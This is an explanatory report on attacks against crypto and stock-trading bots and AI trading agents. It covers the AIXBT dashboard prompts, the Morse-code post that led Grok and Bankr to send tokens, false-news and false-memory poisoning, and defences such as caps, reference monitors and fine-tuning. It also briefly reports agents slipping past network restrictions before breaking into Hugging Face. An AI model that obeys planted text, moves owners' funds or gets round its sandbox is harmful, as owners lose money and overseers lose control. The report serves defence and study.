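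Some attackers set traps for bots that trade ahead of other people. On Ethereum, anyone can see many trades before the network carries them out. A bot can look for a large pending purchase, buy the same token just before it, and sell just after it raises the price. JaredFromSubway, one of the most active of these bots, lost about $7.5 million on 20 June 2026. Blockaid's *The predator becomes the prey* (2026) explains that the attacker created imitation tokens and rigged markets that seemed to offer a profit. To trade there, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to move its coins. Those permissions stayed open, and the attacker later used them to take the bot's holdings in a single transaction.

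The bot apparently had no sensible limit on how much it would commit for a small gain. In May it had put up more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing the order of transactions.

Among conventional bot exploits, this trap is the most similar to false news. The attacker didn't need the bot's keys, because false evidence of a profit led the bot to give up control of its coins. But producing that evidence required building fake tokens and markets, which is more work than publishing a false story in a single post.

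### Earlier research on misleading numerical models

Researchers had studied similar attacks on trading models before language models began to trade. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked models that forecast price movements from the order book, the list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. They looked for small extra orders that would make a forecast wrong. In general terms, the attacker solves this problem:

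$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\delta) \le B$$

$x$ is the real order book, $\delta$ is the attacker's extra orders, $f$ is the model, and $y$ is the correct forecast. $L$ measures how wrong the model is, $c$ is the cost of the extra orders, and $B$ is the attacker's budget. For example, a model might forecast no change when buying and selling are balanced, but a few extra buy orders at the right prices could make it forecast a rise.

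In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues designed small changes to a stream of share prices. An attacker could prepare these changes in advance and reuse them at different times, without knowing which model the victim used.

Both studies used recorded market data, so they don't show that anyone could make money this way. A real attacker who added orders to the book would risk having them filled, and cancelling them quickly would amount to spoofing. An attacker who changed the price stream would need to get access to the data before the victim received it.

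Language models can make such attacks more damaging because a model that controls a wallet can carry out a command to send its funds to the attacker, whereas a misled numerical model can only return a wrong forecast.

### AIXBT

AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on crypto markets on X, also had a wallet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* (2025), an intruder got into its control dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two prompts instructing it to transfer money. The agent sent the attacker 55.5 ether. The database treats these details as allegations, and its record relies on a single news report.

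The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives a slightly different account. It describes the two prompts as malicious replies and suggests that the attacker used social media posts to coax the agent into paying. The agent's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and called it a hack of the dashboard.

The two accounts may describe the same events. If the dashboard controlled what the agent read or posted on X, outsiders could have mistaken prompts the intruder queued there for replies. 0rxbt had a reason to prefer the break-in explanation, since a break-in reflects less badly on the agent than being tricked by a stranger. But the team also paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, which fits a break-in.

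The thief needed unauthorised access, as in a conventional hack, but then used it to give instructions to a language model. Because the prompts arrived through the operator's own channel, even a model that was good at rejecting commands from strangers might have sent the ether.

AIXBT's account said the agent's core systems were unaffected. The Block describes the wallet as one the agent used to build model portfolios, so keeping it separate may have limited the loss. Holders of the agent's own token also lost money, at least on paper, because its price fell more than 21% that day.

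### Grok and Bankr

Bankr is an AI assistant that trades, transfers and launches crypto tokens when its users ask in plain language, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, therefore had a wallet too. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

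In early May 2026 an X user posted a message to Grok in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs what followed from public posts and the blockchain record, because the user had deleted the original message. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, a plain-English request for Bankr to send tokens. Bankr treated this as an order from the wallet's owner. On 4 May it reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address, although the attacker never had the wallet's key.

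Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly increased the amount or range of transfers it could make. CryptoSlate and The Insider say the attacker found the token already in the wallet, while BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) say the attacker sent it there as a gift. If the attacker did send it, Bankr's rules let a stranger expand a wallet's permissions without its owner's consent, which would be a flaw whichever models were involved.

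The theft is hard to blame on either model alone. Grok decoded a puzzle, which would have been harmless if no payment system had been reading its replies. Bankr carried out a command from an account that did control the wallet. The failure was treating one model's public reply as permission to spend money.

An ordinary software mistake made this attack possible. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies in order to prevent this kind of attack. The team didn't carry that block over when it rewrote the agent for the latest version. Bankr has since added a stronger block, and account owners can stop the agent from acting on replies on X.

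0xDeployer also said that the attacker had returned 80% of the funds and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. According to TodayOnChain, a group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return money only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the recovery depended on identifying the thief and would be hard to repeat against a more careful one.

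### The fourteen Bankr wallets

On 19 May, about two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It promised to reimburse all losses and stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches while it investigated (Bitcoinist, 2026). Bankr didn't give a cause in its announcement.

Several news reports blamed another attack through Grok. Their main source was Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, who suggested that the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr. The Merkle (2026) presents this as his analysis, but it also reproduces his original post, in which Yu writes in Chinese that the explanation came from a reply by Bankr's bot.

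That makes the explanation much weaker. The bot is a language model that answers questions on X, and nothing in the post shows that it had access to the investigation. The bot could have repeated what people had written about the earlier theft. The Merkle also seems to have mixed up the two incidents, since it describes encoded messages such as Morse code. It also calls the 14 wallets internal to Bankr, whereas Yu wrote that they belonged to users.

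The theory also doesn't explain how an attacker could have used Grok to spend from 14 other users' wallets. The first theft worked because Grok's account controlled Grok's wallet. By the same rule, a reply from Grok shouldn't have allowed anyone to spend from wallets that belonged to other accounts. The attacker would also have needed to get past Bankr's block on Grok, which Bankr had strengthened after the first theft.

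The evidence for stolen keys isn't conclusive either. The entrepreneur Austen Allred lost ether from a wallet linked to an AI assistant project. He said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist takes as a hint that the attacker had the private keys. But a command sent through a public post might not appear as a login, so this evidence fits both theories. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check for malware. That advice makes sense after a key theft, but a company that didn't yet know the cause might also give it as a precaution.

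Bankr's announcement supports counting this as a confirmed theft. The public evidence doesn't support counting it as a confirmed case of prompt poisoning.

### A conventional theft and an honest mistake

On 26 October 2026 a thief stole from wallets belonging to nine users of Bloom, a trading bot on Telegram. The thief tested one wallet for each trader with small transfers, then took the largest balances first, according to BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Hacker stiehlt 1 Million USD*. The main theft took 94 seconds and left behind about $57,000 in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. When the thief came back for more of it, the wallets no longer held enough SOL, Solana's own currency, to pay the transaction fees, and the owners rescued most of what remained.

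The reports seem to disagree about whether the attacker obtained the victims' private keys. BTC-ECHO says every transfer was signed with those keys and nobody had explained how the attacker got them. According to EconoTimes' *Bloom Trading Pledges Full Reimbursement After Solana Theft Worth About $947,000* (2026), Bloom says no keys were accessed or leaked and blames a flaw in another company's software that let the attacker run code remotely.

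Both explanations could be true. Someone who can run code inside a company's systems may be able to make those systems sign a transfer without copying the key. HashDit, a blockchain security project, found that Bloom's bot for Ethereum-style blockchains creates wallets through the company's servers and warned that it stores the keys centrally. If the Solana version works similarly, that would explain how one flaw exposed several users. But the flaw is Bloom's own finding, and the blockchain record shows only that the transfers had valid signatures. Neither explanation involves a language model that acted on false or malicious text.

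An agent can also lose money without an attacker. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and sent its entire holdings instead. Finder reports that it had been trading for less than three days and that its creator, an OpenAI employee, had told it to "make no mistakes". On the blockchain, this loss would look much like the theft from AIXBT, because both agents made valid transfers to an outside party. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to see what each agent had read and what it was trying to do.

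Some crimes involve AI trading only as bait. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a website that offered an AI agent to trade crypto around the clock. The download installed malware that replaced the victim's browser wallet with a copy that sent the wallet's password to the attacker. No working agent was involved, so this was an ordinary password theft.

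### Why the dollar figures differ

Reports of the same incident often give different figures for the loss. The number of coins stolen is usually more reliable than the dollar value, because the blockchain records the number and price changes don't affect it.

| Incident | Amount taken or sent | Dollar figures | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | 55.5 ether | $100,000 and $106,200 | Rounding |
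| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | 3 billion DRB | $150,000 to $200,000 | Different prices for the token |
| Fourteen Bankr wallets, May 2026 | Unconfirmed | $150,000, $170,000 and $440,000 | The figures measure different things |
| Bloom, October 2026 | About 9,408 SOL | $947,000 and $953,000 | A price difference of about 64 cents per SOL |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | All the bot's holdings | About $250,000 | A single figure, from the bot itself |

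The total stolen from the 14 Bankr wallets was probably more than $150,000, but nobody has confirmed it. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) gives $150,000 as the total that Bankr promised to repay, but Bitcoinist reports that some users lost as much as that from a single wallet. The Merkle estimates a total of at least $170,000. Yu found $440,000 in three wallets linked to the attacker, but some of it may have come from elsewhere.

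The dollar figures for DRB may also overstate what the attacker could keep. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the theft, and a large sale of a little-known token tends to push its price down. Lobstar Wilde's estimate of its own holdings may overstate what they could be sold for, for the same reason.

For Bloom, the number of wallets also varies slightly. BTC-ECHO gives 48 and the company gives 49, but both attribute them to nine users.

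### How the classes compare

The table compares conventional exploits with two forms of prompt poisoning. "Works as designed" means the software operates normally, even if its design was unwise.

| Class | What the attacker corrupts | Access needed | Works as designed? | Repeatable? | Traces | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Control of the wallet | The keys or the system that holds them | Yes, once the thief has the key | Until owners move their money | Signed transfers to a new address | New keys and wallets |
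| Faulty code | The program's behaviour | A way to reach the flaw | No | Until developers fix the flaw | Server logs and transfers | Corrected code |
| Spoofed orders | Apparent supply and demand | A trading account and capital | Yes | Many times a day | Patterns of cancelled orders | Surveillance and prosecution |
| Manipulated oracle | A price that programs trust | Enough capital to move the price | Yes | While the market stays thin | Large trades before a withdrawal | Several price sources and lower borrowing limits |
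| Trap for a bot | An apparent chance of profit | The ability to create tokens and markets | Yes, but with unsafe permissions | Until the bot's rules change | Fake tokens and open permissions | Narrow, temporary permissions |
| Commands to an AI agent | Text that the agent obeys | From a public account to the operator's dashboard | Mostly, though access checks may fail | With new wording, until the operator limits the agent | Prompts or posts, then a transfer | Limits on who can give orders and where money can go |
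| False evidence for an AI agent | What the agent believes about the market | Sometimes only a public account | Yes | With each new story | A normal order and perhaps a deleted post | No settled repair |

Real incidents often span more than one row. AIXBT's attacker broke into a dashboard and then gave the agent commands. The attack on Grok's wallet relied on a missing safeguard, which is a fault in the code, and perhaps also on a gift that expanded the wallet's permissions. Bloom's thief may have exploited faulty code to gain control of keys.

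AIXBT's team needed to secure both the dashboard and the agent. Only training the model to refuse suspicious requests would have left the intruder with access to the dashboard, and if the team had just changed the passwords, the next person to get a command past the agent's safeguards could still have emptied the wallet.

Prompt poisoning is also harder to fix completely than most code flaws. Once developers correct a flaw like Banana Gun's, the same attack stops working. Bankr's block on Grok prevents one form of attack, but an attacker may be able to use another account, another encoding or an ordinary false story. A transfer limit applies regardless of what text the agent reads, although it can't prevent a bad trade within the limit.

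### No confirmed case of an induced bad trade

In the thefts from AIXBT and Grok's wallet, the agent sent coins to the attacker. No public report confirms that an attacker has used false information to make a deployed AI agent place a bad market trade. The evidence for that kind of harm still comes from experiments such as Wang and Saxena's.

Conventional bots have lost money to false signals. Coscia's false orders drew other traders into bad prices, and JaredFromSubway lost its money after it took rigged trades. There is no obvious reason why AI agents would be exempt. The lack of a confirmed case involving an AI agent may be because such attacks are rare, since Wang and Saxena estimated a profit of only about $10 per agent, or because nobody has recognised one.

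A theft is easy to notice because money has moved to an unfamiliar address. A trade that an attacker tricks the agent into making is harder to notice, because the agent buys the stock through the usual broker at the market price. The seller could be anyone, and the trade may even make a profit.

A loss doesn't prove an attack either, because genuine trades lose money all the time. Suppose that an agent's return varies by $\sigma$ from one trade to the next and that poisoning lowers the average return by $d$. The number of poisoned trades an owner would need before the difference stood out from chance is roughly

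$$n \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points and $d$ is 1 point, this comes to about 100 trades. A single poisoned trade would have to do about 10 points worse than usual to stand out as clearly. This assumes that the owner knows which trades to examine and how the agent normally performs, so detection would be harder in practice.

To confirm a case, an investigator would have to find the false text and show that the agent read it before it traded. They would then need to run the agent several times on the same data, with and without that text. This may be impossible if the owner didn't save the full prompt or if the AI company has withdrawn the model. Even a clear result would only show that the text changed the decision. The person who posted it might have believed it, so the investigator would also need evidence of intent, such as a profitable trade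 the poster made shortly before the post.

A broker could look for such cases more easily than a single customer could. Robinhood's agents trade from separate accounts, so the company could check whether many of them made the same unusual trade soon after a story that later proved false. It could also check whether another customer had bought the stock just beforehand. But an attacker who traded through a different broker wouldn't appear in Robinhood's records, and only a regulator could easily match the attacker's trades with the agents' trades.

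## Defences and what they cost

Proving that a false story caused a trade doesn't reverse the trade, so an owner also needs defences that work before the agent places an order. Each defence protects only some of the agent's inputs. For example, a filter that finds commands hidden in news articles won't detect a false cash balance.

### Filters that read one item at a time

The obvious defence against false news is a filter that checks each item before the agent reads it and blocks the ones that look false. Wang and Saxena point out that the best-known defences for language models look for commands, which false news doesn't contain.

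They also argue that a filter can't solve the problem from the text alone. An attacker could post exactly the words that a news agency would use to report a real arrest. A filter that sees only the text would make the same decision in both cases, so it must either let the false report through or block the true one.

Most false stories won't match a genuine one word for word, and a filter could use the differences, such as an error an invented report might make in an executive's job title. Wang and Saxena therefore make the weaker claim that the more alike true and false reports are, the more genuine news a filter must block to catch more of the false news. They base this on a small test of wording, in which the effect of a false report of an arrest depended on its source and urgent tone. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so a filter that removed them would hide real events from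 the agent. Wang and Saxena haven't measured how well any filter separates true reports from false ones. Their argument also doesn't apply to a filter that uses information beyond the text, such as what other outlets are reporting.

Even an accurate filter would raise mostly false alarms, because genuine news far outnumbers false news. The share of alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{false item} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

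where $p$ is the share of items that are false, $d$ is the share of false items that the filter detects, and $f$ is its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of genuine items that it wrongly blocks. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is false, the filter detects 95% of false items and its FPR is 5%. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are false and the filter catches 95 of them. It also blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%.

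The language models that Zhang and Stadie tested were much further from that level. They wrongly flagged almost half of the genuine articles, so if 1 article in 1,000 were false, only about 0.2% of their alarms would be right.

A filter that wrongly blocks 5% of genuine items would still stop 95% of the false stories, so its value depends on which genuine items it blocks. Losing a few routine headlines might hardly matter, but the genuine items it is most likely to block are urgent, dramatic reports, which matter most to an agent that trades on news.

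### Signed sources and independent confirmation

A defence can also check who published a story. Wang and Saxena suggest that an agent could act only on claims signed by the company concerned, such as a report in EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. This would rule out a stranger's post. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so a signed claim can still be false. Waiting for a signature is also slow, since US companies generally have four business days to report a major event to the SEC, and a company may never sign a journalist's findings about it.

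The closest test of this idea comes from forecasting. Lu and Zhang gave a forecaster a list of approved publishers, which hardly affected its accuracy when there was no attack. They then added five false articles to its archive. When the articles came from obscure publishers, 14% of the low forecasts rose above 50%, about what chance alone would produce. But when the articles carried the name of an approved publisher, 77% did, compared with 74% without any defence. Such a list is useful only if the program verifies where an article came from instead of relying on the name on it.

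Attackers can also get false stories into genuine channels. In their review of trading agents, Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000 a wire service carried a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, which lost $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. Another hoax came from the Associated Press's own account. The other two, one about the drug maker Eli Lilly and one about an explosion at the Pentagon, came from fake verified accounts. Wang and Saxena think a check of the source's label would probably have passed all four.

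A model may treat confirmation as necessary even when no rule requires it, but not reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon stories, and nearly all of those replies mentioned a need for confirmation. But it sold every time after the Emulex press release.

Requiring a second source protects against one hacked account if that source is independent. But an attacker can write several reports that agree, and real outlets often copy one another. Lu and Zhang also tried having the forecaster assess each article separately before combining the results, but 52% of the low forecasts still rose above 50%, probably because several of the articles were false and supported the same answer.

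Confirmation also takes time, and the price may move while the agent waits. The delay matters little to an investor who plans to hold a stock for years, but it could remove most of the profit from trading on headlines.

### A smaller bet on unverified news

The program can limit how much the agent bets on a story without deciding whether the story is true. Wang and Saxena propose a cap on how far one unverified item can change a position. In their backtest, false good news led the agent to place orders of about $16,000 from its $20,000 of buying power. A cap of 10% of buying power would cut such an order to $2,000.

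| | No cap | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Order after unverified good news | $16,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss if the price falls 5% | $800 | $100 |
| Gain if the news is true and the price rises 16% | $2,560 | $320 |

The last row shows the profit the owner could give up because of the cap. Wang and Saxena cite 16% as the usual rise in a company's share price when another company bids for it, so the owner would forgo $2,240 if an early report of a bid were genuine. The real cost would usually be lower, because much of the rise would happen before even an uncapped agent could buy. The agent could also buy more once another source had confirmed the bid. If the price had risen 12% by then, the other $14,000 would earn about $500, for a total gain of about $820.

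The cap shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion, so it raises the owner's average return only if acting on unverified news loses money on average. Suppose the agent gains 1% after buying on a true report and loses 5% after buying on a false one. It then loses money on average only if more than one report in six is false. If just 1 in 1,000 is false, the cap lowers the average return a little but prevents a large loss, as insurance does. But an attacker can cheaply raise the share of false reports.

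The program should apply the cap to the stock rather than to each item. Otherwise eight false posts could build up the same $16,000 position. A cap on selling is harder to set. If the agent holds $16,000 of a stock and can sell only $2,000 of it after a report of fraud, the owner takes most of the loss when the report is true. Without the cap, a false report can make the agent sell everything.

Wang and Saxena also suggest estimating the reliability of each claim and betting less on doubtful ones. This is more flexible than a fixed cap, but it works only if the estimate identifies doubtful claims. Zhang and Stadie's simple forecasting system rarely flagged an invented event as doubtful, so a bet sized by the model's own confidence might hardly shrink. An estimate based on the publisher and the number of independent reports would be harder to manipulate.

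### Limits that the model can't override

A cap in the strategy prompt works only if the model follows it, so planted text or an edited prompt can defeat it. A developer can instead put the cap in ordinary code between the model and the broker, where nothing the model reads can change it.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 already requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders. These rules don't replace limits set by the bot's owner, because a $16,000 order forced by an attacker would pass a broker's credit check if the customer had $20,000 to spend.

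Wang and Saxena tested limits outside the model in a simulated market for one stock. Unlike their backtest of false news, this simulation let the agents' orders move the price. Each of 400 agents held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The researchers based the chances of buying and selling on answers from three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They then released a false report of an SEC investigation.

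| Control | Average largest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% to 9.6% |
| Hard limits on each agent's holdings and losses | 3.6% |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.1% |

Without any agents, the report lowered the price by 0.1%. The hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall, without waiting for a model to respond.

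The confirmation result follows from the researchers' assumption that no second source would repeat the false report, so it isn't evidence that real checks work this well. When they let the check fail for half of the 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. When they added the halt and the hard limits to this weakened check, the price didn't fall that far in any run.

The halt also stopped trading when nothing was wrong: in an hour without a shock, an average of 0.6 times with DeepSeek's decisions and 2.4 times with Gemini's. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

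Wang and Saxena found that a hard limit should stop an agent from trading rather than sell its shares. When they replaced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss that sold automatically, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 price shocks, because each round of sales set off more stop-losses. But the simulation favours holding, because the stock is always worth $100 and other traders buy it when it gets cheap. In a separate test where the true value fell by 8%, agents without the controls still did worse than investors who held, because the agents sold below the new value. Neither test covers a company that is going bankrupt, where a shareholder would need a way to sell after the agent had stopped.

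The simulated market was also about as easy to move as a thinly traded stock. Wang and Saxena found that a similar crash in a market five times as deep would take about 1,500 agents.

### Controls missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena's review shows that academic designs for trading agents rarely include such controls. Of the 127 papers they screened, 15 described a trading agent in enough detail to assess. They rated each of the 15 on nine measures, four for coping with a market crash and five for security, giving no, partial or full credit on each.

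No design got full credit on any of the crash measures, and 39 of those 60 ratings were no credit. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and TradingAgents took more than four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest setting. On security, designs got full credit in 9 of 75 ratings, in each case because they lacked the vulnerable part, such as a long-term memory, rather than because they had a working defence.

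Some systems also lack protections in their code that their designs include. The released code for QuantAgent lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents all save memories without checking them. ContestTrade and FinRobot can run code written by the model directly on the owner's computer, so a planted headline could do far more damage than a bad trade would.

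These ratings describe papers and research code, not brokers' products, and a company using one of the designs could add its own limits. The scoring may also be less objective than Wang and Saxena suggest. They say their rules leave no room for subjective judgment, but a language model rating the same designs disagreed with them on 53% of the ratings. They take this as a sign that the task needs human experts.

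### Treating the model as untrusted

Planted instructions call for different defences, because the danger is that the model will follow an attacker's orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, argues that developers should assume an attacker can control the model. The model may propose any action, but a separate program called a reference monitor checks each proposal against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. This works only if the agent cannot act without going through the monitor.

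Developers could prevent many attacks if they could fully separate instructions from data. Operating systems do something similar by marking areas of memory so that a program can't run data as code. Language models have no equivalent, and developers can't prove that a model will never obey text marked as data. A strict ban on outside instructions would also make agents less useful, since some tasks require them to follow outside text, such as the manual for a new tool. Separation also wouldn't protect agents from false news.

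The researchers therefore recommend giving each part of an agent only the permissions it needs. In a trading agent, the part that reads news doesn't need to place orders, and the part that places orders doesn't need to withdraw money. One unnecessary permission can be enough for an attacker. In one of the eleven real attacks the researchers analysed, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for most commands that could send data to unknown addresses. One command had been overlooked, and it let a planted instruction send out secrets.

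The owner of an agent with a crypto wallet can approve a list of recipients and block transfers to anyone else. A list that nobody could edit through the agent or its dashboard would probably have stopped the thefts from AIXBT and Grok's wallet, whereas Bankr's block on Grok's replies closed only one route. Patlan and colleagues warn that such lists are impractical for people who often deal with new addresses, and that an attacker may be able to alter the list or trick the owner into adding an address. The owner could instead confirm each risky transfer by phone or email, but frequent confirmations defeat the purpose of automation.

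A reference monitor may suit trading agents better than general assistants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that policies are easiest to enforce when a program has a fixed set of possible actions, and an agent that can only buy and sell listed stocks comes close. Turning the owner's wishes into rules is still difficult. A program can easily enforce "never put more than 10% in one stock", but "avoid risky companies" requires judgment.

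The monitor could also track where information came from, label all outside text as untrusted, and forbid certain actions that depend on it. But a model mixes everything it reads, so the monitor has to treat every output as dependent on every input. An agent that reads public news before each trade would then produce only untrusted orders, and a ban on such orders would stop it from trading. A more practical rule would let untrusted text influence small trades but never transfers or changes to the strategy.

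Critics object that a capable model could find a way around any such controls. OpenAI's agents, for example, got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software before they broke into Hugging Face. The researchers reply that the restrictions were incomplete, because the service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That is reasonable, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route.

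### Protecting memories and account records

Patlan and colleagues tested several defences against false memories in CrAIBench, their set of crypto tasks. Warnings in the system prompt greatly reduced the success of instructions planted in outside data but did much less against false memories. Three ready-made detectors helped only a little when added to an agent based on GPT-4o. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the false memories even though the researchers let it flag almost 10% of harmless requests. DataSentinel flagged 40% of harmless requests and hardly reduced the attack success rate. Patlan and colleagues think the detectors failed because a false memory looks like a record of an instruction the agent has already accepted, not a new command.

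Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 crypto requests with false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. They then tested it on 31 short tasks with 121 attacks.

| | Original model | Warning in the prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.9% | 83.9% | 87.1% |
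| Tasks completed under attack | 44.6% | 19.0% | 85.1% |
| ASR | 85.1% | 55.4% | 1.7% |

The warning prevented about a third of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but it also cut the number of user tasks the agent completed under attack by more than half. After fine-tuning, only two of 121 attacks succeeded, and the model did no worse at ordinary tasks. These results depended on the training examples. A model trained only on attacks completed about 80% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. When the researchers left the written reasoning out of each example, 8.3% of attacks succeeded.

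These results are promising but narrow. Each test task needed only one step, and the model had trained on attacks of the same general kind. Patlan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had studied the fine-tuned model and designed new false memories for it. A bot owner who rents a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it.

Developers can reduce the risk without changing the model by recording who wrote each memory. The program should store this in a separate field that the model can't edit. It could then ignore strangers' messages when the owner asks for a transfer, which would have stopped the false rule from spreading between users of ElizaOS. But groups that manage money together would lose some of the benefit of a shared memory. Labelling the agent's own notes is also difficult, because a note that summarises a false post needs to keep the post's untrusted label. Wang and Saxena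 suggest holding uncertain entries in a separate store until they have been checked, although this slows the agent's learning.

False account records are easier to deal with because the broker has the real ones. Before each order, the program can ask the broker for the current positions, cash and pending orders, and replace the agent's records with them. In the earlier example of an agent that bought the same position twice, this check would have shown the 160 shares that the false record hid. A similar check on prices would have shown that Apple hadn't fallen to $100. Checking adds one or two requests per decision. The check fails if an attacker controls the connection to the broker, so the code that makes the request should be separate from the model's tools.

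### Which defences researchers have measured

Many of these defences are still proposals, and the evidence for the others comes from different kinds of test.

| Defence | What it protects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads one item | News and posts | An argument and tests of models as judges, but no test on a trading agent | Blocked genuine news |
| Signed or approved sources | News | A test on forecasters; only proposed for trading agents | Missed early reports |
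| Confirmation by a second source | News and data tools | Simulated market, where the check worked by assumption | Delay |
| Central aggregation of analysts' reports | Reports within a team | Measured on trading agents, with conflicting results | Extra time and model calls |
| Larger or newer model | All text | Measured on trading agents; partial protection | Higher price, slower decisions |
| Cap on unverified news | Size of a trade | Proposed | Smaller gains from true news |
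| Hard limits and automatic halts | The account and the market | Simulated market | False halts, blocked trades |
| Warnings in the prompt | Planted instructions and false memories | Measured on simulated crypto tasks, including trading | Fewer completed tasks |
| Fine-tuning | False memories | Measured on short crypto tasks | Training, and access to the model |
| Minimum permissions and approved recipients | Transfers and tools | Proposed, with support from past attacks | Less flexibility |
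| Records of who wrote each memory | Memory | Proposed | Less sharing, slower learning |
| Checks against the broker | Positions and cash | Proposed | Extra requests |

Tests can also overstate how well a defence works. Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can learn about the defence and keep adjusting. When researchers have tested defences against attackers who adapt, the attackers have usually succeeded, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that they didn't need much more effort. This applies both to models trained to ignore commands in data and to filters that look for those commands.

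Wang and Saxena collected published results on attacks against recent models. In one set of tests, planted instructions succeeded 11% to 30% of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another study, adaptive attacks succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. The models and tasks differed, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to adapting the attacks, and none of the tests involved trading.

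#### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

An agent that ignores all news has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for false news, but it also misses every real event. Researchers therefore need to report both a defence's ASR and the share of genuine news it blocks, which is its false positive rate (FPR). Suppose filter A leaves an ASR of 20% and blocks 1% of genuine news, while filter B leaves 10% and blocks 15%, so neither is clearly better. To compare them, researchers can loosen B until it also blocks only 1% of genuine news. If B's ASR then rises to 30%, A is the better choice for an owner who can accept a 1% FPR.

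Wang and Saxena designed a standard test on this principle. A developer places a defence in front of their trading agent, replays the same false stories and measures the remaining ASR at a range of FPRs. The test includes an example defence that looks for suspicious wording, scores each item against market indicators and other sources, and then limits the trade according to the score. They haven't published results for it.

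For comparison, the agent without a defence has an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.7% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0%, and the team with an aggregator has an ASR of 9.5% and an FPR of about 0%. The team's FPR is weak evidence because it was measured on only eight ordinary decisions and no genuine dramatic news.

Their own figures contradict their claim that a filter would be a material improvement on this team if it halved the attack success rate (ASR) while blocking no more than 5% of genuine news. Halving the ASR from 61.7% would leave it at about 31%, more than three times the team's, and the filter would also block more genuine news than the team does. A fair comparison would require testing both defences on the same stocks with the same mix of false stories and genuine breaking news.
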